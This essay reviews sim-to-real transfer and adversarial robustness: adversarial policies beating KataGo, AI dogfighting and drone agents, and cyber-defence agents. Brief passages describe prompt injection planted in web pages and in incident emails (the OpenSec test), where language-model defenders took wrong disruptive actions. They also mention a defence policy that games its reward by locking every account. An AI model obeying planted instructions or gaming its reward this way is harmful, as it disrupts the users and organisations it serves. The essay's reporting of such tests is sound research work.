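Training an opponent to beat a particular agent can reveal large differences between agents that ordinary matches hide. In the card game Legends of Code and Magic, *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) found that agents closely matched head to head were 28 points apart on this test, though it ran the training only once for each agent. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applied the test to several ways of training against a whole population of opponents, including league training and policy-space response oracles (PSRO). These generally produced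 agents that were harder to exploit than one trained as a single player, but the exploiting agent eventually beat every one of them more than half the time.

Self-play makes agents harder to exploit in some games. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) trained opponents against successive versions of an agent for Liar's Poker, a bluffing game. The opponents won about 1.0 units a round against a version with 10,000 steps of training, and about 0.25 against versions with much more training.

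### A weak Go program that beats a superhuman one

The board game Go lets us study the problem of the opponent separately from the problem of the simulator, because its rules are completely known and a program can practise in a perfect copy of the game. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research organisation FAR.AI, gives two more reasons to expect Go programs to be unusually hard to exploit. Their designers mainly want them to withstand an opponent, and the programs search through possible sequences of moves before they play.

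In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They froze a copy of it and trained an adversary from scratch to beat that copy. The adversary learned only from its own moves and predicted KataGo's replies by running KataGo's network. It could give the network any position and see the output, but it could not inspect the weights. It trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo, then against later versions that searched more deeply.

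The researchers' first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. Training it took 0.13% as much computation as training KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. Because this could look like a technicality, the researchers barred KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result, then trained a second adversary.

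The second one used about 14% of KataGo's training computation and found a more serious weakness. It induced KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. Typically KataGo put its own chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The attack also worked on the original KataGo, without the restriction on passing:

| Positions KataGo searched per move | Adversary's wins |
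|---|---|
| None | 100% of 1,000 games |
| 4,096 | 97.3% of 1,000 games |
| 1 million | 82% of 50 games |
| 10 million | 72% of 50 games |

The last figure comes from only 50 games, so it is uncertain by about 12 percentage points either way. Searching ten million positions takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, and KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it searches 4,096 positions.

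Amateurs beat the adversary, even though it beats KataGo and KataGo beats professionals. A single Elo rating for each player can't represent this cycle. A training program that chooses opponents by Elo would rate such an adversary by its results against all the stored players, and might seldom select it.

People could use the attack too. One of the researchers, an expert player, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without help from a computer. The researcher won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, an enormous advantage. By contrast, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, had a two-stone head start when he beat KataGo in an official game in July 2026, as 천 (2026) reported in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*, and he apparently won by ordinary good play.

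A KataGo developer explained the weakness in a comment under *Beyond the Board*, a post about later work on the attack. Rings of stones are rare in self-play, so KataGo had too little data to learn how to handle them, and the lessons it learned from the many other fights between large groups didn't transfer well. Better play may have made the weakness harder to find, if strong players have little reason to build such rings.

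Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo for practice and game analysis since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited its weakness before them. An agent in combat or trading would face opponents with much more reason to look for such weaknesses.

Real opponents might also have less access to the agent they want to beat. Wang and colleagues needed a copy of KataGo that they could run as often as they liked, and a military would try to keep its policies secret. Without further training, their adversary won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other strong programs. Secrecy therefore offers some protection, but human players who learned the idea behind the attack used it to beat several other programs.

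### Attempts to repair KataGo

In December 2022 KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with the ring attack already under way. The original adversary soon lost nearly every game. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the repaired program, and it won 47% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence again after more than twice as much of the extra training. A newly trained adversary that still captured rings won 65% of games against the December 2023 version at the same depth of search. Another, using the same tactic, won 56% against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move.

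They also found a different kind of attack, which won 91% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions, a superhuman setting. In this attack, KataGo gives away two stones and then can't take one back, because the "superko" rule forbids repeating an earlier position. According to KataGo's developer, similar shapes are usually harmless and the rule almost never matters, so the network had apparently learned to ignore it. When he changed the rule, the network's predictions in these positions didn't change at all.

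As a second defence, the researchers trained an adversary to beat KataGo and then trained KataGo to beat the adversary, in each of nine rounds. The final KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries, but the ninth still won 42% of games when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. A new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the total computation used to train the final KataGo, won 81% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it searched 4,096.

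The third defence replaced the type of network. KataGo used a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board. KataGo's developer had suggested that this design might make it misjudge large groups. Tseng and colleagues trained a new Go program that used a transformer, the design behind language models, but it lost 78% of games to an adversary using another version of the ring attack. With the convolutional design ruled out as the cause, they consider self-play itself a likely one, since an opponent with the same strengths and way of reasoning may never explore the positions that both misjudge.

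KataGo has since moved to transformers, and *Transformers are here*, by the Go analysis service AI Sensei, reports that the new network misreads fewer complicated fights. The win rates above are for older networks and may be quite different for the new one. But the experiment with a transformer gives little reason to think that the change removes the weakness by itself.

Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one *fixed* attack takes little computation. In their arms race, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as training against them. They therefore suggest looking for faster ways to generate varied attacks, or letting a program keep learning while opponents probe it. They also propose PSRO, which might find such attacks during ordinary training. That last idea calls for caution, because PSRO helped in *Reinforcement Learning* but still left agents that a trained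 opponent could beat.

Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Poker programs often use methods designed to approach unexploitable play, and programs built this way have beaten professionals. Still, the Go results are strong evidence that an agent that beats every human expert can still lose to a weaker opponent.

### The same remedies for language-model agents

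Liu and colleagues argue that developers of language-model agents are rediscovering problems that roboticists have studied for years. Their research agenda applies the four sources of the sim-to-real gap to software. The agent observes text, and real users make typing errors. It acts by calling software tools, and a real system may offer several with similar names. Tools that always work in training can time out in use. A reward for getting the right answer may leave out the delay and expense of getting it.

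In their main example, an agent may understand a request in Chinese and choose the right tool, but fill in the tool's settings in Chinese when the software accepts only English. In an earlier study they cite, switching the request from English to Chinese raised GPT-5's error rate from 13.5% to 28.5%, and that of an open model, Qwen3-Next-80B, from 5.5% to 46.5%. Stronger models have since replaced both. Unfamiliarity with the language can't be the whole explanation, because all five models in the comparison made fewer errors in Igbo than in Chinese, although the internet contains far less Igbo.

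Liu and colleagues recommend testing agents with such faults added on purpose, including misspelled requests, decoy tools, failed connections and hidden fees. *AgentRobustBench* applies the same idea to training, where agents practise on examples with noisy text, temporary errors and distracting tools, much as a simulated robot practises with varying friction.

This is a sensible way to prepare an agent for accidents, but it is weaker preparation for an attacker. Random typing errors don't depend on the agent's weaknesses, while someone who plants instructions in a web page can keep rewording them until the agent obeys. The FAR.AI essay cites work in which language models remained exploitable even after extensive training against attacks. In 2023, FAR.AI knew of no machine-learning system for a non-trivial task that had withstood a well-resourced attack.

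## Air combat: from simulated dogfights to real aircraft

Air combat researchers have moved trained agents from a simulator to full-size fighters, mostly in public. The work began with AlphaDogfight, a contest that the Applied Physics Laboratory ran for DARPA in 2019 and 2020. DARPA chose eight teams, including a university research institute, several small companies and the defence contractor Lockheed Martin. Their methods ranged from pure machine learning to expert systems, in which people write the rules. Every team flew the same open-source model of an F-16 in one-on-one gun fights.

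The laboratory gave the teams practice opponents of increasing skill. The simplest, "Zombie", flew straight and level. A scripted one recognised the state of the fight and chose a response from a short list. If a team's aircraft closed in from behind, for example, it could slow sharply so that the team's aircraft overshot. The strongest had learned by self-play.

The teams' agents struggled just to fly the aircraft at the first trial in November 2019, according to *DARPA*, Aviation Week's account of the contest. By January, the leading agents were making moves that looked to pilots much like basic fighter manoeuvres.

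### What the 5-0 win measured

In the final, in August 2020, Heron Systems, a small company that did not usually work for the Defense Department, beat Lockheed Martin 16 kills to 4. Its agent then won all five fights against "Banger", an F-16 pilot with more than 2,000 hours in the aircraft and a graduate of the Air Force's weapons instructor course. In the first four fights, it shot him down during the early passes. In the fifth, Banger held out longer by manoeuvring aggressively and taking the fight down to the minimum permitted altitude. Heron's earlier agents had broken that limit in almost half of their defensive situations, but the company had since trained its agent to stop doing this.

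Five wins against one pilot are a small sample. They show, with 95% confidence, only that the agent would win more than about 55% of such fights against him.

The simulation also differed from real flying, mostly in ways that favoured the agent:

- The agent always knew the exact position and motion of both aircraft. A real one would have to estimate its opponent's from sensors.
- Neither side fired a gun. An aircraft did damage by keeping its opponent inside a cone one degree wide and 3,000 feet long, so the agent never had to learn when to pull the trigger.
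- The simulation left out the safety rules of real practice fights, which forbid pilots to pass within 500 feet of each other and restrict head-on gunshots. Both aircraft broke these limits routinely, but Banger said that years of obeying them had made him uncomfortable with such attacks.
- Banger sat in a chair with a virtual-reality headset. This one helped him, since he didn't have to endure the physical strain of hard turns.

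The first and third of these matter most, because Heron's agent won mainly by accurate forward gun attacks. Perfect information made its aim better than any real sensor would allow, and without the rules it could take shots that pilots aren't allowed to take in training. But Banger said that in a real war against a single adversary, he would love to have an autonomous aircraft take that shot.

Accounts differ on how much practice the agent had. Heron spoke of at least 4 billion training examples over about five weeks. Aviation Week also calls them "billions of dogfights" and puts the agent's experience at 30 years, while other coverage put it at 12. The examples were almost certainly simulator steps. Heron's agent moved its controls about ten times a second, so 4 billion steps come to about 12.7 years of flying, whereas 4 billion one-minute dogfights would take about 7,600 years. Thirty years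 of flying would take about 9.5 billion steps, which is consistent with "at least 4 billion".

### Agents in a real F-16

DARPA had planned to fly the agents on small drones next, but it skipped that step and saved a year or more. In December 2022 four developers, including the Applied Physics Laboratory, loaded their agents into the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that engineers can program to handle like other aircraft. The agents flew the real jet, but their opponents and weapons were still simulated. A safety pilot sat on board to take over if anything went wrong. According to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), the team had no major problems but found some differences from the simulated results, which the programme manager said were to be expected.

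The team then used real data to narrow the gap. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the team retrained the agents daily and reprogrammed them overnight. Over 21 flights up to September 2023, it also changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. A learned policy is a large set of numbers, not lines of code, so this figure probably reflects conventional engineering around the agents more than what they learned.

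In September 2023 the X-62A fought a crewed F-16. The pilots began with defensive manoeuvres, then moved on to offensive ones and finally to nose-to-nose passes, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. If that was their closing speed, they would have covered the remaining distance in about 1.1 seconds.

These agents had to obey the rules that the 2020 contest left out. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* quotes a Defense Department statement that the team had developed new ways to "train and test" agents for compliance with them. The rules covered collisions with the ground and other aircraft, the airframe's limits, combat training, and whether there was a clear line of fire. The designers checked compliance separately, rather than relying only on a penalty added to the old reward, and kept a person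 in the cockpit who could switch the agent off.

Kohler (2024) reported in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that the safety pilots never had to take over during the dogfights. That is encouraging but can't establish a low failure rate. Even if all 21 flights had been dogfights with identical software, 21 flights without a takeover would be consistent with a takeover on as many as 13% of flights.

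The Air Force and DARPA did not say who won. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, told a conference that in DARPA's comparison of crewed and uncrewed fighters, "The AI wins routinely with the way they structured the test". He attributed this to speed, saying the best pilot needs a few tenths of a second to react and an AI needs a microsecond. The microsecond figure is misleading because, although a computer may calculate that quickly, Heron's agent changed its controls only every tenth of a second, and a real aircraft also takes time to respond. An agent like Heron's would still be quicker than a person, but by a much smaller factor.

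### Drone racing as a measured transfer

Drone racing has published results, which the X-62A flights lack. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, a small drone that raced using only its onboard camera, motion sensors and computer. Its software estimated the drone's position from the camera and sensors, and a policy trained in simulation turned this estimate into flight commands.

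Swift raced three human champions, who had a week to practise on the track. It won 15 of 25 races and beat each of them more often than it lost:

| Opponent | Races | Swift's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Alex Vanover | 9 | 5 |
| Thomas Bitmatta | 7 | 4 |
| Marvin Schaepper | 9 | 6 |

Swift also set the fastest time, about half a second ahead of the best human run.

The simulator alone was not good enough, so the researchers flew the policy on the real track and measured how the drone's motion and position estimates differed from the simulated ones. They built these differences into the simulator and trained the policy further. They needed only a small amount of real data because a drone's errors on a fixed course are fairly regular.

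Swift lost ten races. Four of the losses involved a collision with the opponent, four involved a collision with a gate, and in the other two Swift was slower. Swift always flew the course as fast as it could and did not adjust its tactics to its rival. The races are therefore good evidence that skill at controlling a fast aircraft can transfer from a simulator, but little evidence of how an agent would perform against an opponent who adapts. Swift's vision also depended on the track looking much as it had when the researchers collected their data.

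In April 2025, a drone from Delft University of Technology beat human champions in a knockout race in Abu Dhabi. It had a single camera, and a neural network trained in simulation sent commands straight to its motors.

### Why long-range combat is harder to simulate

By 2026 AI systems routinely flew mock dogfights, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*. But most modern air combat takes place beyond visual range, where pilots find each other with radar and other sensors and fire missiles from many miles away. A dogfight simulator mainly has to predict how two aircraft will move, while a long-range simulator also has to predict what each side's sensors will detect, how jamming will affect them, and whether a missile will hit.

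Engineers can measure their own side's equipment, though the data are often classified. They have to guess at much of the enemy's equipment, which the enemy can also change. In a dogfight the physics is well known and the opponent's behaviour is the main uncertainty, but at long range both are uncertain.

DARPA's *AIR*, a page on the successor to its dogfighting programme, lists difficulties that earlier research had avoided, including real sensors, larger groups of aircraft, changing conditions, deception, and incomplete knowledge of both friendly and enemy forces. The programme is building faster models that represent this uncertainty and improve as data come in. Design Development Today reported that one contractor, BAE Systems, uses machine learning to model existing sensors, electronic warfare systems and weapons. Such a model can make training much faster, but an agent may learn to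 exploit its mistakes, as it would with a hand-built simulator.

Long-range fights also develop more slowly. Two aircraft that start 40 nautical miles apart and fly toward each other, each at 500 knots, take 2.4 minutes to meet. An early turn may decide whether a missile hits several minutes later, so an agent has to plan further ahead. Small errors in the simulator also have more time to add up.

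*Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (Dantas, Maximo and Yoneyama, 2026) shows how much a simulator of such a fight may still simplify. Two blue F-16s fought two red ones, starting head-on and 20 to 60 nautical miles apart. Each aircraft followed a hand-written "behaviour tree", a hierarchy of rules for choosing its behaviour. The researchers replaced only one branch, for engaging the enemy, with a policy that chose a heading and a speed and held them for about five seconds. Ordinary rules still handled collision avoidance, reactions to threats, formation flying and the return to base.

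The main part of the reward measured who was pointing at whom. For each pair of one blue and one red aircraft, let a_blue be the angle between blue's heading and the direction of red, and a_red the angle between red's heading and the direction of blue. The pair's score is

(|a_red| − |a_blue|) / 180°

and the reward is the average over all four pairs. If blue points straight at red while red points directly away, the pair scores +1. If they fly head-on, it scores 0.

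When the researchers rewarded each aircraft separately in early tests, the agents pursued conflicting goals and left their formation uncovered. Brazilian Air Force fighter pilots later watched recordings of agents trained with a shared reward and recognised mutual support and coordinated manoeuvres from their own training, though nobody had told the agents to cooperate.

The reward is still only a stand-in for winning, because it doesn't measure whether a missile is about to hit anyone. Suppose both blue aircraft chase one red aircraft while the other red aircraft chases them. The two pairs with the first red aircraft score +1 each and the two with the second score −1 each, so the average is 0, the same as at the head-on start. Dantas and colleagues plan to add the probability of a kill to the reward. They also acknowledge that all the fights took place at a constant altitude, against opponents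 that did not adapt, and that they had not tested the agents on real aircraft hardware.

### The flights of 2026

Several programmes have nevertheless tested parts of this problem in flight on real aircraft. Their flights are stronger evidence for the claim when more of the behaviour was learned in simulation. How much was learned that way is clearest for Saab, the Swedish maker of the Gripen fighter.

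| Aircraft | What the agent did, and how it learned | Conventional parts | Supervision | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-62A, April | Steered towards a target; training method uncertain | Infrared sensor pod and the aircraft's flight controls | Safety pilot who can switch it off | Live test |
| VENOM F-16, by July | Controlled the flight; training method uncertain | The F-16's core software, unchanged | Pilot aboard with a switch | Live test |
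| Two FQ-44As, October | Flew coordinated tactics; share learned in simulation uncertain | Airframe and its basic flight control | No one aboard; "semi-autonomous" by design | Live test |
| Gripen E, announced in November | Flew long-range combat scenarios; learned by reinforcement learning in simulation | Flight-critical software, kept apart from the agent | Crewed fighter | Live test |

The AI agent in the X-62A flights did not have the perfect information that agents had in 2020. Ryan (2026) reported in August, in *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*, that the agent completed 27 intercepts in eight flights. It used data from an infrared sensor that followed a real T-38 jet, whereas earlier tests had relied more on simulated target information. But an intercept only requires getting into position, which is easier than beating a pilot who is trying to win. A parallel programme tested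 safety rules meant to keep an autonomous aircraft within limits that its operators set, whatever agent is flying it.

The VENOM programme makes such tests less dependent on one unusual aircraft. Its engineers fitted ordinary F-16s with a kit that lets an agent control the flight and the sensors, and a pilot can flip a switch to change between human and AI control. DARPA (2026) plans to use the jets as testbeds for several long-range combat agents. It also says "many hard questions remain" about how such agents would perform and whether people could trust them in war. The tests will be part of AIR, and one contractor's work on AIR runs through 2028, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *STR moves forward on DARPA AIR job to develop artificial intelligence* (2025).

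The FQ-44A is one of the US Air Force's "collaborative combat aircraft", uncrewed jets meant to fly alongside crewed fighters. *FQ-44A Fury* (Καραϊωσηφίδης, 2026) reports that two of them flew coordinated air combat manoeuvres over a test range in Nevada on 26 October. *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reports that the tactics were for fighting beyond visual range. The software, Hivemind, comes from Shield AI, which bought the AlphaDogfight winner, Heron Systems, in 2021. The purchase doesn't show that Hivemind's tactics came from self-play, because programmers can also write formation flying and many tactics by hand.

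Earlier that month, an F-22 pilot took control of an FQ-44A in flight, according to *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (D'Urso, 2026). This is closer to the intended arrangement, in which a person directs the uncrewed aircraft and its software works out how to follow the instructions.

"Beyond visual range" can also mean something much less demanding than winning a long-range fight. NAVAIR (2026), the US Navy's aviation command, used a similar phrase for a mission by an autonomous aircraft out of its remote operator's sight. Such a mission tests whether a drone can work at a distance.

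The U.S. Air Force has already awarded production contracts for two designs of collaborative combat aircraft and plans to buy more than 150 by the end of the decade (*Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*). It buys the software separately and expects to choose its main supplier by summer 2027. A high score in simulation won't be enough for suppliers to earn their full licence fee, because the software must also give pilots what they need in combat, which the Air Force will judge partly from operators' feedback. The production contracts commit the Air Force to using the aircraft later, but the autonomy is still in live tests.

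### The Gripen agents

Saab's flights are the clearest case of transfer from simulation to long-range combat on a full-size fighter. On 28 May 2025, the company first flew Centaur, an agent made by Helsing, which controlled a Gripen E and told the pilot when to fire. Nordic Defence Sector reported that a second, crewed Gripen played the opponent and that a safety pilot in the first could take over. GovConExec cites Helsing as saying that Centaur was trained by reinforcement learning over more than 500,000 simulated flight hours.

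The agent moved quickly from simulator to aircraft. A Saab executive told European Security & Defence (2025) that the real integration work began in April and that the agent flew eight weeks later. How well the agent fought is less clear. TWZ's *Saab’s Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* quotes Marcus Wandt, a Saab test pilot who flew with Centaur, as saying it was "not a given" that a human would beat an opponent with AI support. Wandt knows the system well, but he also works for its manufacturer, and his opinion can't replace a win rate.

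In November 2026 Saab announced that it had flown its own agents on the Gripen E. The agents had trained over millions of simulated flight hours and controlled the aircraft in long-range combat scenarios, as Halldale's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials* reported. Saab had been testing its agents in the air for about two years, according to AIN's *Sweden's Saab Lifts Lid on AI Fighter Agent Development* (2026). The agents had also practised tasks such as assessing damage after an attack. The Gripen E's design separates mission software from the functions that keep the aircraft flying, so engineers can change an agent without rewriting the flight controls.

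Peter Nilsson, the Saab executive in charge, said the agents were ready for operational deployment. In his view the only delay was the time Sweden's air force and its procurement agency would need to take them into service, which might be "months, or single digits of years". But this is a manufacturer's judgement of its own product, and an air force would still have to decide whether to rely on it.

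Saab also expects much faster training from a new computing centre with 1,152 Nvidia processors. AIN reports that the new computers can run a one-hour test flight a billion times in the time the older ones need to run it 1,200 times. This works out to nearly 870,000 flights per processor, which seems more plausible for a simple simulator than for one that models radar and jamming in detail.

### Battlefield drones learn mainly from recorded images

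Small attack drones in the war in Ukraine already use AI in combat, but most of their autonomy does not seem to have come from training in simulation, so they offer little support for the claim.

Radio jamming often cuts the link between a drone and its pilot just before impact, so developers added software that recognises and follows a target in the camera image. The pilot chooses the target, and the drone flies the last stretch by itself. In *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, Kateryna Bondar (2025) estimated that such autonomous navigation could raise the share of successful strikes from 10–20% to 70–80%.

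The learned part is mainly image recognition. People label vehicles, guns and soldiers in recorded pictures, and a network learns to find similar objects in new ones. Conventional guidance software can then keep the target in the centre of the image and steer towards it. Nobody has to simulate a battle, and the network doesn't learn tactics by trial and error. Training does require footage, and the war has produced an enormous amount of it. *Ukraine collects vast war data trove to train AI models* (Reuters, 2024) reported that one Ukrainian system had gathered 2 million hours of drone video.

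Russia's V2U attack drone also seems to find its way by comparing its camera's view with stored pictures of the terrain. The drone, which Ukraine's military intelligence described in 2025, uses AI to search for targets.

Some developers may also use simulators to generate artificial training images or to test a drone's guidance. That alone would not make the drone simulation-trained in the sense meant here, because its network would still be learning to label images, not to win fights. A drone that had learned in simulation to evade interceptors or coordinate an attack with other drones would qualify.

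These drones have gone further into real use than any of the fighter agents. A person has usually chosen the target, but nobody can stop the attack once the link is lost. The drones show that a rival can bring autonomy into use quickly, which supports the third premise. But they also show that autonomy for an easily recorded task can reach real use without a simulator, and in this case it did so before the fighter agents.

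## Cyber operations: practice networks made of real software

Engineers can copy software exactly, whereas a flight simulator always gets some of the air, the engines and the sensors slightly wrong. A practice network can therefore run the same operating systems, databases and mail servers as a real company. Its builders still have to imitate the employees who use the machines, the security staff who watch them, and the harm that follows when an attacker steals something.

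Many researchers nevertheless train cyber agents in abstract simulators, where a computer network is a table of yes-or-no entries and no real software runs. These simulators suit small, task-specific neural networks, which need an enormous amount of practice. Language-model agents can type commands and read the replies, so developers can train and test them on real software in cyber ranges and capture-the-flag exercises.

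### A network as a table

*Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop of 25 specialists, describes the usual abstract design. The defending agent observes a row of numbers, perhaps a 0 or 1 for each machine to show whether an intruder has been detected there. It picks an action from a short menu, such as scanning a machine or restoring it to a clean state. In one example, the agent loses 2 points when an attacker compromises a machine, loses 1 point for restoring a machine, and gains 0.1 for leaving the network alone.

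Numbers like these determine how readily the agent intervenes. Suppose an intruder would stay for ten steps unless the agent restores the machine, and the agent loses the 2 points at each step the intruder stays. The agent then loses 20 points if it ignores a real intrusion, and 1.1 points, counting the lost bonus, if it restores the machine. It should therefore restore the machine whenever the chance of an intrusion is above 5.5%. If the machine is a busy server, and restoring it really does 15 points' worth of damage, the right threshold is about 76%.

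Hicks and colleagues divide the sim-to-real gap for cyber defence into two parts. The "virtualisation gap" is the difference between the practice network, including its users and attackers, and the real one. The "modelling gap" comes from the way designers turn a network into observations, actions, time steps and rewards. Even a perfect copy of a network would not close the modelling gap. For example, some simulators tell the agent which machines an intruder controls, which the workshop's participants called "magic" because no real defender has that information. Many simulators also make attacker and defender take turns, but on a real network both act at once and a scan may take minutes.

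A British defence research programme tried to move an agent from a simulator, PrimAITE, to a much more realistic system of virtual machines and hardware. According to Hicks and colleagues, the attempt had some success, but only after a great deal of engineering.

### Moving a policy to another simulator

A policy that has learned something general about attacking networks should still work in someone else's simulator. Saika, Du and Piplai (2026) tested this in *Crossing the Cyber Divide*. They trained attack policies in a simulator called CyberWheel, then ran them without retraining in NetSecGame, which has a fairly similar design.

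The two simulators represent networks differently, so the researchers wrote rules to translate between them. The rules express each machine's condition as a stage in an attack, from discovering the machine to taking data from it. The policy chooses which machine to advance to the next stage, and the rules turn that choice into a command the simulator accepts. In one version, the researchers also trained an encoder, a small neural network that makes observations from the two simulators look alike.

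| Version | Wins in CyberWheel | Wins in NetSecGame |
|---|---|---|
| No translation | 21.7% | 13.5% |
| Translation rules | 99.1% | 47.4% |
| Translation rules and encoder | 60.5% | 45.2% |

Choosing actions at random won 0.2% of games in NetSecGame, so the policies clearly carried over some skill. But the policy that was almost perfect in the simulator it was trained in lost more than half its games in a similar one. The policy with the encoder did no better outside its training simulator. Saika and colleagues say that the encoder reduced the gap in performance between the two simulators by 70%, from 51.7 to 15.3 percentage points, but the gap shrank only because the policy did much worse in the simulator it was trained in.

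The encoder mattered far more in CyberBattleSim, a Microsoft simulator that represents networks very differently. There, the policy with translation rules alone hardly acted and won none of its games, while the one with the encoder won all 20. The test used only one network layout.

Saika and colleagues also compared their policies with one that ran on emulated machines, which run real services, so attacks can actually succeed or fail. After translation, their policies' mix of actions was closer to that policy's. However, an agent can use the right mix of actions on the wrong machines. The researchers left full tests on emulated machines to later work, and expect mismatched software versions and delayed results to cause problems.

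Flaws in the training task also make high scores hard to interpret. In *SoK*, a survey of reinforcement learning in cybersecurity, McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026) checked 66 prominent papers from 2018 to 2025 for 11 common pitfalls. Every paper had at least two, and the average was 5.8. Thirty-nine papers did not fully specify the task, for example by leaving the reward unclear. In 23, the model of the task was at least partly wrong. McFadden and colleagues give the example of a defence policy that earns a high reward by locking every account. Only seven of the papers were about autonomous network defence, so the average may not be accurate for that field.

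### Why defence is harder to score than attack

Measures that keep attackers out of a network, such as locking every account, can also stop people from working. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, 2026) measured this trade-off on 37 virtual machines at a Swedish defence research range. Simulated employees exchanged emails and opened files while an automated tool attacked the network. Every 30 seconds the defending agent checked for new alerts. It could shut down a machine, cut it off from other parts of the network, or wait, but it had no command to bring a machine back online.

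The trained agents learned from 2 million steps in a simulator. At 30 seconds per step, that much practice would have taken almost two years on a single copy of the range. One agent trained with perfect alerts, and another with false alerts and missed attacks, each at a rate of 1%.

For scoring, each machine had ratings from 1 to 5 for confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A). The cost at each step was

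cost = Σ(C + I) over machines the attacker controlled + ΣA over machines the defender had shut down

Cutting a machine off cost half as much as shutting it down. The researchers ran 134 two-hour episodes with automated defenders, and five people with experience in log analysis also tried the task. These are the average total costs with simulated employees present, followed by the costs of the attack and the defence:

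| Defender | Attacker taking a direct route | Attacker exploring widely |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 2,883 (2,883 + 0) | 10,875 (10,875 + 0) |
| Responds to every alert by a fixed rule | 9,525 (1,479 + 8,046) | 12,157 (2,050 + 10,107) |
| Agent trained with perfect alerts | 13,205 (1,435 + 11,770) | 14,270 (1,815 + 12,456) |
| Agent trained with imperfect alerts | 5,812 (1,655 + 4,157) | 8,597 (3,032 + 5,565) |
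| People | 2,956 (2,141 + 815) | 2,875 (1,806 + 1,069) |

The agent trained with perfect alerts limited the attacker's damage about as well as any other defender, but it was the most disruptive because it disabled so many machines. Training with imperfect alerts helped a lot, much as domain randomisation helps robots, but the resulting agent still did worse against the direct attacker than a defender that did nothing.

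The problem was false alerts. While employees were working, each kind of attack alert had on average a 3.3% chance of appearing falsely at any step, which amounts to about eight false alerts of each kind in two hours. The better agent had trained with a false-alert rate less than a third as high, and a more realistic rate might have made it more cautious. People were best at ignoring false alerts, but their averages are rough because only two or three people faced each attacker.

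The ranking also depends on how heavily intrusions are weighted relative to outages. Intrusions would have to be weighted about 3.4 times as heavily for the better agent to beat doing nothing against the direct attacker. Against the exploring attacker, the agent would still beat doing nothing even if the weight on intrusions were 29% lower. A company has to choose these weights before training, and it may have no good way to compare a stolen payroll file with an afternoon's lost work.

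An attacker's main score is much simpler, because it depends on whether the agent reaches the payroll machine. In most exercises, the agent loses only time when an attempt fails. Real attackers also risk alerting the defender or damaging machines that belong to somebody else. Designers can leave these risks out of the score and still train an agent to break in, whereas a defence score that ignores the disruption from shutdowns trains an agent to shut everything down.

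Language models have had the same trouble when used as defenders. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) gave four models 40 simulated incidents to investigate through logs, alerts and emails, some of which contained instructions the attacker had planted. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and DeepSeek 3.2 isolated a machine, blocked a website or reset a user's account in every incident, and at least one of these actions was wrong in 90–97% of incidents. Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted in 85% of incidents and made such a mistake in 72%. Barnes describes most of the models as acting indiscriminately, which seems too strong, since they averaged fewer than 1.5 wrong actions per incident. Stronger models have since replaced all four.

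This test rewarded the wrong behaviour. It capped the penalties for wrong actions, so Sonnet 4.5, the most restrained model, earned the lowest reward. Barnes says a high total reward isn't enough to justify using a model.

### Practice on real software

In a capture-the-flag exercise, the agent has to break into a deliberately vulnerable program or machine and find a secret string, the "flag". A cyber range is a network of several machines that the agent has to get through to reach its goal. Both can use ordinary commercial software, so an attack that works in the exercise should also work on any real machine with the same software and settings.

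Ranges are slow and expensive compared with a table of entries. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that in December 2026 the fastest successful run on the UK AI Security Institute's hardest range took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. A million such runs would cost $50 million and take about 600 years if run one after another. Developers can run many copies at once and use shorter exercises, but training on ranges works best for an agent that already knows a lot and needs fewer attempts.

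It is unclear how much of a language model's hacking skill comes from reinforcement learning in such exercises. A developer could find out by training only one of two identical copies of a model in ranges, then testing both on networks neither had encountered. No developer appears to have published such a comparison.

General training must account for a good part of the skill, because finding a weakness in a program requires understanding code, which models learn from text and ordinary programming tasks. The agents with the most impressive results on realistic networks are language models, which start with a vast amount of human knowledge. Hicks and colleagues, however, see an advantage in reinforcement learning agents that can start without it, since attackers often exploit the assumptions of a system's designers.

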